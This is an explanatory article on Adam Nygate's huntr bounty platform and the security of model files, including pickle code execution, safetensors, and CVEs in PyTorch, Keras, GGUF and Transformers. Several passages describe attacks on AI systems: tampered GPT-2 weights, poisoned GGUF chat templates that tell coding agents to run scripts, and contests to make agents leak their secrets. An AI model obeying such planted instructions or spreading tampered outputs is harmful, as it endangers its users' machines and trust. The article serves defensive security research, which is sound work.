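# Adam Nygate and huntr on malicious model files and unsafe serialization formats

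## Adam Nygate, huntr and the risk in a downloaded model

People share AI models as files, and some common file formats let a file run code on the computer that opens it. For example, an engineer might need a model that sorts customer emails by topic, find one that a stranger has posted on a public site, and load it with a line or two of Python code. The model may sort emails well, but whoever made the file could also have put instructions in it that the computer carries out during loading, before the engineer uses the model. Those instructions run with the engineer's own access, which on a work laptop could easily include source code, cloud passwords and customer records.

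A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Training is slow and expensive, so developers save the finished weights to reload later or share. Saving objects from a program's memory to a file is called serialization, and rebuilding them from the file is called deserialization. Deserialization is risky with pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, because a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call functions. An attacker who controls the instructions can run any program on the victim's machine, which is called arbitrary code execution. Developers share models on sites called model hubs. Anyone with an account can upload a file to the largest, the Hugging Face Hub.

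Adam Nygate founded huntr, a website that now pays people to find flaws of this kind. In this arrangement, called a bug bounty, an outside researcher reports a flaw privately for a reward, and the developers get a chance to fix it before attackers learn of it. If the flaw is real, it may also receive a CVE, a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2025-1550 covers a flaw in Keras, a library for building neural networks. A huntr researcher discovered that a malformed Keras model could run code as soon as somebody loaded it. Huntr's blog also explains versions of the engineer's case, including one with a malicious pickle inside a model for PyTorch, another widely used library.

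Nygate built huntr before it had anything to do with AI, so his part in the work on malicious model files is easy to overstate.

### From open-source software to AI

According to The Org's career profile, *Adam Nygate*, Nygate has worked as a developer at two smaller firms, a solutions architect at Wisenet, a senior security architect at the British government's digital service and cyber security lead at the consultancy BJSS. He has a degree in cyber security from Edith Cowan University in Australia. He took up programming when young by writing hacks for a zombie game, according to the notes to *It's about the journey not the destination*, an episode of huntr's own podcast, bug huntr. The notes also call him "the brain behind the idea" of huntr.

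Nygate founded 418Sec, the company behind the idea, with Jake Mimoni and Jamie Slome. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates 418Sec's public huntr repository to 25 March 2020. The site, then at huntr.dev, covered open-source software in general, meaning code that anyone may read and reuse.

In *How a startup wants to help secure the open source ecosystem*, a guest post on Amazon's open source blog, the founders, Nygate, Mimoni and Slome, argued that developers read mainly a small share of projects and those with direct corporate sponsorship, while most open-source code gets much less attention. They were objecting to the old idea that "many eyes" make open code safe because, if enough developers read it, somebody will spot the flaw before it hurts anyone. A bounty is one way to pay people to review code they otherwise wouldn't.

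Huntr.dev paid people for fixing bugs as well as for finding them. It also automated some of the triage (sorting real reports from mistaken ones) to save software maintainers work, according to Nygate's biography in the notes to The MLSecOps Podcast's *Exploring AI/ML Security Risks* (2023). When Protect AI bought the site, it said that huntr.dev had more than ten thousand researchers and in 2022 had become the world's fifth-largest CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers. The ranking presumably reflects the number of entries issued, so it is a poor guide to how serious the flaws were.

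Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security products for machine learning, announced the purchase in August 2023. Nygate became its head of product for threat research, apparently before the announcement, since The Org dates his start to July. The site moved to huntr.com and limited its bounties to AI and machine learning.

In an unsigned Q&A about its move to AI, huntr acknowledged "a change from the original vision for huntr.dev". Maintainers whose projects were not on the new AI list lost its support for handling vulnerability reports. Huntr advised them to save their data elsewhere, since it guaranteed access only until 30 November 2023. The founders had set out to help the neglected majority of open-source projects, and most of those projects were now out of scope. Huntr argued that AI had become the neglected part, because others had put wide effort into securing the software supply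 chain (the outside code that a company builds on) but had overlooked machine learning.

The relaunch was not yet about dangerous model files, either. In 2023, Huntr's working definition of an AI vulnerability was a flaw that an attacker could use to read or alter a model or its training data without permission. The main example in Protect AI's press release was a flaw in MLflow, a widely used system for managing machine learning projects, that let attackers take over a cloud account and steal the models in it. The first contest offered $50,000 and concerned Hugging Face Transformers, a software library. The model is the target in both the definition and the MLflow example, whereas in the engineer's case the attacker uses a model to attack the engineer's computer. Huntr later took up that second kind of flaw in a separate programme that accepts reports on every model format, according to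 Huntr's *New top bounty*.

### Who runs huntr now

Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest cybersecurity companies, bought Protect AI, including huntr, in 2025. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on 22 July that the deal was complete and described Protect AI's technology and staff as a future "cornerstone" of Prisma AIRS, its product line for AI security. It later built Protect AI into version 2.0 of Prisma AIRS. Ian Swanson, Protect AI's former chief executive, became the vice president in charge of product for Prisma AIRS.

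The announcement doesn't mention Nygate, and his current job is uncertain. The Org still lists him at Protect AI, which no longer exists as a separate company. Happenstance's *Adam Nygate* lists him in Seattle as an "AI/ML security product leader" and the founder of huntr and 418Sec, with no current employer. That profile appears to be machine-compiled and has entries as late as June 2026. He may well have moved to Palo Alto Networks with his colleagues, but there is no good public evidence that he runs huntr today, and it would be a mistake to treat huntr's recent decisions as his.

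Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, a researcher who signs up enters a contract with Palo Alto Networks, Inc., which decides at its own discretion what prizes to pay.

The new owner has changed the platform a good deal. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, a post signed only "The Huntr Team", announced a move from bug bounties to competitions, with a launch on 12 June 2026. Contestants get an AI agent, such as a stock brokerage assistant or a medical triage bot, in a sealed-off test environment and try to make it break its rules. They don't have to write reports; software detects whether an attack has worked, and a contestant's place on a leaderboard determines the prize.

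The same change ended the programme that Nygate had founded the site to run. Huntr set 30 June 2026 as the last day for new reports on open-source software, and said that any report still unprocessed on 31 July would stay private and earn nothing. It said a major reason was to relieve maintainers of sorting through reports.

That work had become a serious problem for some of them. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects, stopped accepting reports from huntr. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the foundation's security staff wrote that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". They suspected that the cause was the spread of AI writing tools, or perhaps the closure of other bounty programmes. They said that most reports the foundation receives now involve such tools, but that the ones from huntr seemed especially sloppy.

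This is a problem for the "many eyes" argument. A bounty pays people to look for flaws, but somebody has to read the reports they send, and on an open-source project that is often a volunteer. Apache's complaint was about software reports, so it isn't direct evidence about the quality of reports on model files. But the incentive to send weak reports is much the same for both, and the usefulness of a model-file bounty also depends heavily on who checks the reports.

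The model file programme survived the change. Huntr at first promised the community "ample notice" of any changes to the programme and said it would process every pending report before converting the programme into a competition. A later version of the same text omits both promises and describes the programme as "staying put whilst we see the results of the launch". The programme remained open to ordinary reports, and huntr planned to convert it at some point.

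### Who made the case about model files

Nygate himself has made very little of the public argument about model files. In his best-known statement, from Protect AI's August 2023 press release, he said that huntr's mission "now exclusively centers on discovering and addressing OSS AI/ML vulnerabilities" (OSS is open-source software). He also mentioned trust, data security and responsible deployment, and said he was thrilled to be expanding the rewards for researchers, but he did not mention model files.

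The same month, he was a guest on an episode of Protect AI's MLSecOps Podcast from the Black Hat security conference. The other guests were the security writer Daniel Miessler, the threat modelling expert Adam Shostack and Christina Liaghati of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The questions were broad, such as what the largest threat to AI security was at the time. The published notes include the questions and a biography of each guest, but not the answers. Nygate may have discussed model files there or in one of his other podcast appearances, but he has made no known written statement on the subject.

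His colleagues said more. In the 2023 press release, Swanson called the supply chain "a leading area of risk" for companies that use AI. He came closer to the engineer's case in an interview for Palo Alto Networks' *Deploy Bravely*. He said that companies have spent ten or twenty years learning to protect data, but models are a new component for security chiefs to worry about, and many good ones are free to download from Hugging Face.

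Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati, two of the Protect AI researchers who checked huntr's incoming reports, discussed practical risks in *AI Threat Research*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast from about spring 2024. Salvati worried most about supply chain attacks because they are outside a company's control. Even a company that inventories its software and restricts what its machines send out can still install something harmful made by somebody else. Customers kept asking McInerney about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in the text that a language model reads. He told them that "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM", and thought the weak point was the ordinary web software around the model. He was talking about text sent to a model that is already running, so his view is compatible with a warning about model files. It suggests that the people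 closest to huntr's reports saw AI security mostly as familiar software security in a new setting. The two also discussed model files directly in another episode, *AI Security*, hosted by huntr's community manager, Madison Vorbrich.

Huntr's blog has the most detailed explanations of what happens when somebody loads a pickle or a PyTorch file, but most of the posts are unsigned. Nygate led product work for the threat research group for at least part of this period and could have contributed to some of them, but crediting him with their contents would be guesswork.

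One argument does carry over from Nygate to the later work, that software security improves faster when more people examine the code. Salvati repeated it on the podcast almost as the founders had made it, saying that an open-source project's security will improve much faster if ten thousand people look at it. Palo Alto Networks now applies the argument to models. *Reporting New Threats*, a page of the company's product documentation, credits a community of more than 16,000 researchers with finding flaws in AI models that traditional databases miss.

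The company also makes money from what huntr's researchers find. Protect AI warned businesses about unsafe model files while selling them Guardian, a scanner that inspects a model file for dangerous content without loading it. Palo Alto Networks is in the same position today, since customers need a licence for its model scanning. Huntr also requires researchers to sign over the rights to their reports so that the company can, among other things, build them into products. This commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the basic claim that loading an unsafe model file can run code, because anyone who knows some Python can test it by making a pickle that prints a harmless message when loaded. The interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how many dangerous models are in circulation and what share of them a paid scanner would catch.

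## How a pickle file runs code, and what safetensors prevents

A pickle can print a message when somebody loads it because a pickle file is a small program. Python includes a simple virtual machine, software that carries out basic instructions one at a time, and loading a pickle runs the file's instructions on that machine. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of safer ways to load pickled models, describes how it works. The machine keeps a pile of values called a stack. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that put a number on the stack or gather several numbers into a list. At the end, the machine returns the value on top of the stack as the loaded object.

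Most of the risk comes from two pickle instructions. One looks up a function by name and puts it on the stack. The other calls that function with arguments (its input values) that also come from the file.

Python has these instructions because some objects are awkward to store as plain values. A programmer can give a class a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Python runs `__reduce__` when it saves the object, and writes the function's name and the arguments to the file. When the file is loaded, the virtual machine calls the function with those arguments and uses the result as the rebuilt object. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, Python saves an array as only the name of a weights file and the name of a function that reads such files.

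But `__reduce__` isn't limited to functions that rebuild things. An attacker can write a `__reduce__` method that returns a function for running operating system commands, along with a command to run. According to *pickle*, the official Python manual page, the file stores only a function's name and location, never its code, so the victim's computer must already have the function. This offers little protection, because Python comes with functions that run commands or treat any text as Python code.

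A file that prints "hello" when loaded needs about five instructions:

1. Look up Python's print function and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "hello" on the stack.
3. Wrap the text up as a set of arguments.
4. Call the function with those arguments and put the result on the stack.
5. Stop and return the top item.

The word appears on the screen at step 4. The print function returns an empty value, so the user gets that instead of a model, which would look suspicious. A real attacker would more likely add a harmful call to a genuine model. Trail of Bits, a security company, notes in its 2024 post *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* that inserting instructions into an existing pickle is easy. The engineer from the earlier example would then get a working email sorter, but the attacker's call would have run before there was a model to examine.

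Users can inspect a pickle file before loading it, because Python comes with a tool that lists a pickle's instructions without running them. Model scanners use the same idea. Python's manual mainly advises, "Only unpickle data you trust." Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle back to 2011, several years before PyTorch existed.

### PyTorch and its restricted loader

PyTorch's developers built on pickle anyway, and it is still the default for saving and loading, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. Pickle is convenient because one command can save arrays of weights together with settings and almost any other Python object.

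A modern PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. The weights are normally stored as raw numbers in separate entries, and a pickle called `data.pkl` contains the instructions for reassembling the model. The danger is in the pickle, which is usually tiny compared with the rest of the file. *Don’t Trust Your Model*, an unsigned huntr post, demonstrates this with a PyTorch model whose `__reduce__` method makes the computer create an empty file in its temporary folder as soon as somebody opens the model with PyTorch's ordinary load command.

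Current versions of PyTorch should refuse to load huntr's example by default, because of a setting called `weights_only`. The setting replaces Python's virtual machine with a stricter one that can't import anything and calls only functions on an approved list, mainly the ones needed to rebuild plain arrays of weights. When PyTorch introduced it in late 2022, users had to turn it on themselves. In November 2024, *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, announced that it was now the default in test builds and would be for everyone from version 2.6, which came out in January 2025. The post illustrated the danger with a recent case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had attacked training runs on a large cluster, partly by putting malicious code into saved models.

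The stricter loader also rejects many harmless files. PyTorch then shows an error message with two options, approving the blocked functions by name or turning the protection off, and a warning to do either only if the user trusts the file. For old files that contain a complete model object and not only its weights, PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the protection off.

For a while, `weights_only` also failed to stop malicious files from running code, as the researcher Ji'an Zhou discovered. In an advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Zhou points out that PyTorch had described this way of loading as safe on its security page. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as vulnerable. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers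 via config injection* attributes the flaw to a neighbouring code path in PyTorch that the setting never covered.

Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and changed the default, so people who kept PyTorch up to date got both improvements together. The flaw mainly gave a false sense of safety to users of older versions who had turned the setting on. The CVE entry appeared in April 2025, about three months after the fix.

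Another flaw in the restricted loader became public in January 2026. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, a crafted file could corrupt memory in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, potentially letting an attacker run code. PyTorch's documentation says memory corruption may still be possible.

Trail of Bits goes further, calling restricted loaders "ineffective defenses" that dedicated attackers can get around, but that seems too harsh. An attacker needs no bug to exploit plain pickle, because the format is designed to call functions. Getting past the restricted loader generally takes a real mistake in PyTorch, which the developers can fix once researchers report it. Still, the record so far is a good reason not to open a stranger's pickle on a machine that matters, even with the restricted loader.

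### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub, released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file has no instructions in it. The format's specification, on Docs.rs, a site for software documentation, divides a file into three parts:

- The first eight bytes are a whole number, the length of the header.
- The header is text in JSON, a common format for structured data. For each array it gives a name, the type of number, the shape (such as two rows by two columns) and the position of the array's first and last bytes.
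- The rest is raw numbers, one array after another.

Take a model with a single array called `w`, containing four numbers in two rows and two columns. Each is a 32-bit number, which takes up four bytes, so the array needs 16 bytes. The header is:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

That is 57 characters. The standard library adds spaces to bring the header up to a multiple of eight bytes, in this case 64. The whole file is 88 bytes long:

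| Position in the file | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 8 bytes | The number 64, the header's length |
| 8–64 | 57 bytes | The header text |
| 65–71 | 7 bytes | Spaces |
| 72–87 | 16 bytes | The four numbers |

The header gives positions relative to the start of the raw numbers, so `[0,16]` means bytes 72 to 87 of the file. The second value in the pair is the position just after the array's last byte.

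Real files differ mainly in size. A programmer's post on Zenn, a Japanese site for developers, shows part of the header from a small language model's file. The header is 30,368 bytes long, and the first array it lists has 49,152 rows and 576 columns. At four bytes per number, the array takes up 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the range given in the header.

To load the example, a program reads the first eight bytes, reads the next 64 as text, and copies 16 bytes into an array labeled `w`. It can also check that the shape and the byte range agree before it copies anything. A pickle loader looks up some of the names in a file among the functions installed on the computer, but a safetensors loader uses names only as labels. If an attacker changed `w` to the name of a dangerous function, the safetensors loader would give the array that name without running the function.

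Trail of Bits reviewed safetensors in 2023. According to an online course chapter, kshirol-dev's *File Formats*, the review confirmed that the format "cannot execute arbitrary code". That fairly describes the layout, but the software that reads the file can still have ordinary bugs, for example in how it handles a header with impossible positions. No review can rule out every such bug, and this one covered only the software of 2023. Trail of Bits seems to have been satisfied, since its 2024 post recommends safetensors by name.

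Huntr's post on pickle doesn't compare it with safetensors. The closest comparison from huntr's side comes from Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, which published it in January 2026. Unit 42 says newer formats are safer because they store only weights, or describe the rest of a model as data instead of code. It adds that most popular AI libraries document pickle's risks clearly and have mature protections against them. This is a fairly mild view of pickle from a company that sells model scanning. Unit 42's main warning was about the software that reads the newer formats.

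### What safetensors leaves open

Safetensors does not show whether someone has tampered with the weights. Trail of Bits altered a small share of the weights in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so that it would claim that drinking bleach cures the flu, and left the rest of its knowledge intact. The researchers used a pickle that edited the model during loading, but an attacker could also save the altered weights as a valid safetensors file. The same post describes two other attacks, one that recorded users' private data and one that added malicious links to summaries. Both replaced parts of the model's Python code, so a file that holds only numbers could not carry them.

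A model also usually comes with other files, such as a configuration file that describes its design, and the software that reads them may not do so safely. Unit 42 found flaws of this kind in three open-source libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which Apple developed with a Swiss university. All three used Hydra, a tool from Meta that builds objects from a written description, which gives the name of the thing to build and the arguments to use. The libraries' developers apparently expected only the names of their own model components there, but Hydra also accepted the name of any function and called it. An attacker could therefore use the file to call a function with chosen arguments, as with a pickle file, even though these libraries could load their weights from safetensors.

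In FlexTok's case, the harmful text could be inside the safetensors file itself, because the file's header has an optional field for notes that can hold any text. The safetensors loader does nothing with these notes, but FlexTok decoded them and passed them to Hydra. Uni2TS worked only with safetensors weights and read its description from a separate configuration file. NeMo bundled the description and the weights into one archive, and NeMo's flaw appears to have existed since at least 2020.

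Palo Alto Networks told the developers in April 2025, and all three have fixed their libraries. NVIDIA's fix checks what a name refers to, which is more reliable than comparing it with a list of forbidden names. Unit 42 had found no malicious models using the flaws as of December 2025. Of more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on the Hub, it found that almost 50 used Hydra in some way. Hydra is dangerous only when a library gives it text from an untrusted source, so these libraries are not necessarily vulnerable. Unit 42 credits the discoveries to its parent company's own Prisma AIRS, but the vendors' fixes and two CVE entries are good evidence that the flaws were real.

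Hugging Face's own libraries had similar problems in 2026. Some models need custom Python code, which their makers upload alongside the weights. The libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. Pluto Security found a way around this in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. An attacker could add one field to a model's configuration file to make Transformers download a code package from elsewhere on the Hub and run it without warning, even with the option off. Storing the weights in safetensors would not prevent this.

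Far fewer people were at risk than suggested by Pluto Security's count of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions over roughly six months. The attack worked only if the victim also had an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and loaded a malicious model. Official assessors recorded no known exploitation in the flaw's catalogue entry, GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026).

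Pluto Security had reported the flaw to huntr on 23 February 2026, but huntr's automated triage closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from two years earlier. The researchers then contacted Hugging Face through GitHub, and a fixed version came out on 4 March. Huntr later reopened the report, accepted it and issued the CVE, which appeared 81 days after the fix.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), published in July, described several ways around the same safeguard in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generation. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so unapproved code could run if the two steps read different content. In one version, an attacker had to change the model on the Hub in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the full download. This has almost no chance of working against a particular person,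 but it could catch an occasional victim if the model is popular enough. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, nearly three months before the researchers published their analysis.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another problem in Transformers, where one loading route overrode the user's choice about custom code and let a malicious model run it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a much less serious one, where the library saved a stranger's code to the computer before asking for permission but still waited for permission to run it.

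Attackers have used configuration files too. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found fake models on the Hub in November 2026 whose configuration pointed to code for stealing passwords and keys. If a user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the code ran before the software read any weights. The Hub showed no warning for one of the models, which contained no weights at all. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

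### Why pickle persists

Safetensors stores only arrays and short notes, and many researchers want to save more. A pickle can hold almost any Python object, so a researcher can save a half-finished experiment with one command and resume it later. With safetensors, the researcher has to store any other data elsewhere, and software that loads that data can reintroduce the problem Unit 42 found.

Developers also keep using pickle out of habit and for compatibility. Kellas and colleagues note that PyTorch is still the main framework for developing models, that its users are familiar with pickle, and that converting models between formats can cause compatibility problems. When developers convert a model to safetensors, they often leave the pickle version alongside it so that older software keeps working. Someone who downloads that model may still load the pickle.

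Some libraries also turn off PyTorch's protection for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, did this because its models need functions missing from PyTorch's approved list. Its users load a model with one ordinary command and may not know that the restricted loader is off.

The move to safetensors is well under way. PyTorch 2.8 added support for the format to its tools for saving very large models. Pyrastra's blog post *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation* reports that safetensors has joined the PyTorch Foundation and that Hugging Face's main libraries already save models in that format by default. But PyTorch's save command still writes a pickle, so developers who follow the basic instructions will keep producing pickle files.

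## What huntr pays for and what its researchers found

Huntr began paying for flaws in model files in October 2024, the month that Protect AI and Hugging Face started working together to scan the Hub. Until then huntr had paid for flaws in the source code of AI software. The newer programme requires researchers to show that a file does the harm. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, an April 2025 update on the partnership, describes the programme as a way to get many outsiders looking for new kinds of "model file vulnerability". Huntr uses this term for a flaw that an attacker exploits through a model file.

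### From a report to a payment

Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability*, the programme's entry page, describes two categories of vulnerability. Deserialization flaws let an attacker's content do damage while software loads the model. Backdoors are harmful behaviour deliberately hidden in the model itself, such as a branch in its calculations that changes the answer when a particular input appears. Huntr also accepts reports that fit neither category.

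According to huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive*, the researcher must describe the problem precisely, give steps to reproduce it, and explain what damage it could do. This usually means building a sample file. The Hugging Face page *Gated security PoC artifact* is for one such sample in ONNX, a format for moving models between AI libraries. Only the reviewers' account, protectai-bot, gets access to the file.

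Huntr aims to review each report within 45 days. Under Palo Alto Networks' current terms, payment may take up to two months after that, and researchers agree not to dispute Huntr's decision on a prize.

In March 2026, huntr's maximum payment was $1,500 for a flaw in pickle files and $3,000 for any other format. In June 2026, its *Select your report type* still listed a maximum of $3,000 for model files, and $1,500 for flaws in open-source code. Some of huntr's posts give the maximum as $4,000, but its post about a malicious PyTorch file gives both $3,000 and $4,000 a few lines apart, so the higher figure may be a mistake or a leftover from another price list. Huntr sets each payment according to its own view of the flaw's severity and impact, and has described its pricing method as unfinished. When it moved to competitions, it listed haggling over amounts among the faults of ordinary bounties.

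The programme was still taking reports in mid-2026, when Huntr last described its status. Huntr's newer competitions pay for different work, such as *Inside Job*, which closed on 14 September and offered $15,000 for getting three AI agents to reveal the tools and secrets they were supposed to protect.

### Why a pickle flaw earns less

Huntr pays least for pickle, the format that is easiest to abuse. It doesn't explain why in its terms, but its other rules suggest a reason. Pickle runs code by design, so defenders learn little from another pickle file that does so. Under its *Participation Guidelines*, which cover open-source software, huntr normally treats a report that a local library loads pickle files as informational, unless the software lets remote users upload a pickle.

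A flaw is more surprising in a format with a better reputation than pickle. The engineer from the earlier example might refuse a stranger's pickle file but open a GGUF file without hesitating, and a scanner might not check for that kind of attack.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Huntr's *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties* puts safetensors, GGUF, Keras and Joblib in its high-value group, and pickle and obscure formats in a lower one. But Joblib, a Python tool for saving large objects, is built on pickle and has much the same problem. Its higher ranking suggests that huntr also considers how many people use a format and what the company's scanner needs. The post also puts tricks for evading the scanner in the high-value group. That makes sense for a company that sells a scanner, but it makes huntr's prices a poor guide to which formats are most dangerous.

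### Unchecked sizes in GGUF files

People mostly use GGUF to run language models on their own computers. The format has no equivalent of pickle's instructions, but much of the software that reads it is in C and C++, where a mistake can make a program write outside the memory it has reserved.

A GGUF file's header gives the number of notes about the model and the number of arrays. GGML, a library that loads these files, used both numbers without checking them, according to Huntr's *GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*. It multiplied the number of entries by the size of one entry to decide how much memory to reserve. If the number of entries was large enough, the result was too large to store and wrapped around to a small number.

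For example, suppose a program can count only to 255, so 256 becomes 0, and each entry takes 16 bytes. A file declares 17 entries, which need 272 bytes. The program calculates 272 − 256 = 16 and reserves room for only one entry. It then writes the other 16 entries over the neighbouring memory. GGML worked with far larger numbers, but the error was the same. Often the program would crash, but an attacker who controls what is written to the neighbouring memory may be able to take over the program. GGML had a similar bug in how it handled the lengths of pieces of text.

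The fix is to compare each number with a sensible limit before reserving memory. Huntr credits the discoveries to a researcher called retr0reg, though only huntr's own statement supports this. The post lists no CVE numbers or fixed versions, so users can't tell from it which versions of GGML are safe.

Attackers have since used GGUF files in a way that needs no memory error. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark scanned the Hub's 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models. The attackers had edited the chat template, a short script in the file that formats each prompt. In two of the models, the altered template made every reply start with a command that would unpack and run a remote-control program hidden after the weights. The other three gave AI coding agents instructions to download and run a script.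 The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November 2026, but that doesn't show how many computers they infected, since a person or an agent presumably still had to run the command.

### Function names in Keras files

A Keras file is a ZIP archive that contains the model's weights, metadata and a configuration. For each layer, the configuration specifies a Python module and an object in that module, normally a layer class.

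*Inside CVE-2025-1550*, by Mevlüt Akçam, describes how Keras would import whatever module a model file's configuration named. At first this seemed of little use to an attacker, because Akçam could make Keras fetch a dangerous function but not call it with chosen inputs. Akçam then found that the loader code that connects layers would call the function with inputs from the same configuration. The result is close to what happens with a pickle, and the configuration alone was enough for an attack.

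Akçam's attack worked even with Keras's "safe mode" on. Safe mode mainly defended against Lambda layers, which store a programmer's own Python code inside the model. The attack needed no code in the file because it used functions already on the computer. Huntr's *How to Hunt Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Model File Formats* advises treating a stranger's model with Lambda layers like a script, and gives similar advice about ONNX models that need custom code.

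The flaw affected Keras from version 3.0.0 until 3.8.0 fixed it, according to *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. INCIBE lists two severity scores, 7.3 out of 10 on the current scale and 9.8 on an older one. NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* (2025) attributes the lower score to Google. That score seems fairer, because the attack works only if somebody loads the file.

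It is less clear who found the flaw first. In its introduction to Akçam's article, huntr says that Akçam discovered it before Google filed the CVE. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), links to a write-up by Tower of Hanoi but not to huntr, and lists the source of the discovery as unknown. Two groups may well have found it independently.

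In March 2026 Vulners, a search engine for security flaws, added a huntr report of another Keras flaw, in which a weights file could contain a link to a different data file on the victim's computer. Keras followed the link without warning, which got around an earlier fix and could expose the linked file's contents.

### Archives that write outside their folder

Vulners added another huntr report on Keras the same day, about how the library unpacks archives. Many model formats are ZIP or tar archives, so this flaw, called archive slip, can appear in all sorts of loaders. (Huntr's post on archive slip also counts GGUF as an archive format, which it isn't.)

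Every item in an archive has a name, which the loader uses to decide where to write it. An attacker can choose a name that points outside the intended folder, or include a link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another part of the disk. Either method lets the attacker write a file outside the intended folder. Writing the file doesn't run any code by itself, but the attacker's code can run if the file replaces one that the computer runs automatically.

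A loader should check where each item would end up and reject anything outside the folder it is unpacking into. According to the report, Keras instead compared each location with the folder the program was running in, which may not be the same folder. The report has a severity score of 8.9.

Huntr's post describes two other cases without naming the frameworks, so readers can't find out whether the developers fixed the flaws. HiddenLayer, a competitor, gives more detail about a different case in its *Innovation Hub*, which lists CVE-2024-0129. This flaw let a malicious model write files anywhere on the disk when a victim loaded it with NVIDIA's NeMo. Version r2.0.0rc0 fixed the flaw.

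Huntr's scanner now catches simple versions of archive slip, and Huntr calls archive slip alone "basically dead for bounty purposes". A researcher can still earn a good payment by combining it with a more serious flaw, such as one that lets code run during loading.

### The llamafile dispute

A llamafile packs a language model and the program that runs it into one file that works on several operating systems. Retr0reg noticed that some parts of the file stay the same from one model to the next and showed that an attacker could put commands there that run when the user starts the model.

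Huntr passed the finding to Mozilla and to llamafile's lead developer, who didn't consider it a vulnerability. There was no faulty check to fix, and huntr agreed that it was "not a vulnerability per-se", comparing it to the old technique of hiding malware in an ordinary program.

The developer had a good point, since anyone who starts a llamafile has chosen to run a program, and an attacker who can alter a program can make it do almost anything. But many users probably think of the file as a model and take less care than they would with a stranger's program. Protect AI later added a check for harmful llamafiles to Guardian, its scanner. This is consistent with the developer's point, because a scanner should warn about a dangerous file even if the software that opens it works as intended.

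### What the reports had in common

By April 2025 the programme had received more than 200 reports, a little over one a day. Protect AI said its teams had worked through them and used them to improve Guardian. It didn't say how many were valid, were duplicates or earned a bounty, so the total mostly measures researchers' interest.

Protect AI drew four themes from these reports and other research. Many attacks depend on the libraries installed on the victim's machine, so one that uses PyTorch can reach far more people than one that needs an obscure library. Researchers also found ways to hide harmful content from scanners, such as compressing it or putting one model file inside another. Attackers could also exploit features for extending a library, such as custom layers, as in the Keras case. This was still a problem in 2026. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino,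 2026) reports that flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library received three CVE numbers. The last theme was combining several weaknesses so that each one looks harmless to a scanner.

Protect AI gave no numbers for these themes, so we can't tell which is most common. Two of them, hiding content and combining weaknesses, are largely about evading scanners. huntr pays well for such evasions, so the themes may partly reflect what it rewards.

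### Private reports and early warnings

Outsiders can't easily test that, because huntr doesn't promise to publish model file reports. It states in its terms that it can't confirm whether a finding will get a CVE number or when it will become public. But for open-source code, huntr's guidelines set publication for 90 days after the report, and maintainers could ask for more time. Palo Alto Networks' terms also forbid researchers to disclose their findings to anyone else, but let the company share them as it sees fit.

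There are decent reasons to keep a report private. Publishing it can help copycats, and people keep using old versions of a library long after the developers have fixed the flaw. But if the report stays private, outsiders can't check whether the flaw was serious or whether the affected developers heard about it, and makers of other scanners can't add protection.

The Zero Day Initiative, another bug bounty programme, handled a similar flaw more openly. Its *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) includes a dated history. The organisation sent its report to an unnamed outside bounty programme in November 2024, the vendor rejected it that December, and the Zero Day Initiative published it a year later. Publication lets readers judge how both sides behaved, but it could also alert attackers to a flaw that the vendor had declined to recognise.

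The best outside evidence about huntr comes from its reports on source code, which do become public. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) covers 6,427 of them, on both AI projects and other software. Of the AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5% still had no fix after publication, compared with 0.3% of the flaws in other software. Ayala and Garcia take this as a sign that AI flaws are harder to fix. However, the reports on other software were mostly older, so developers had had longer to deal with them, which could explain some of the gap.

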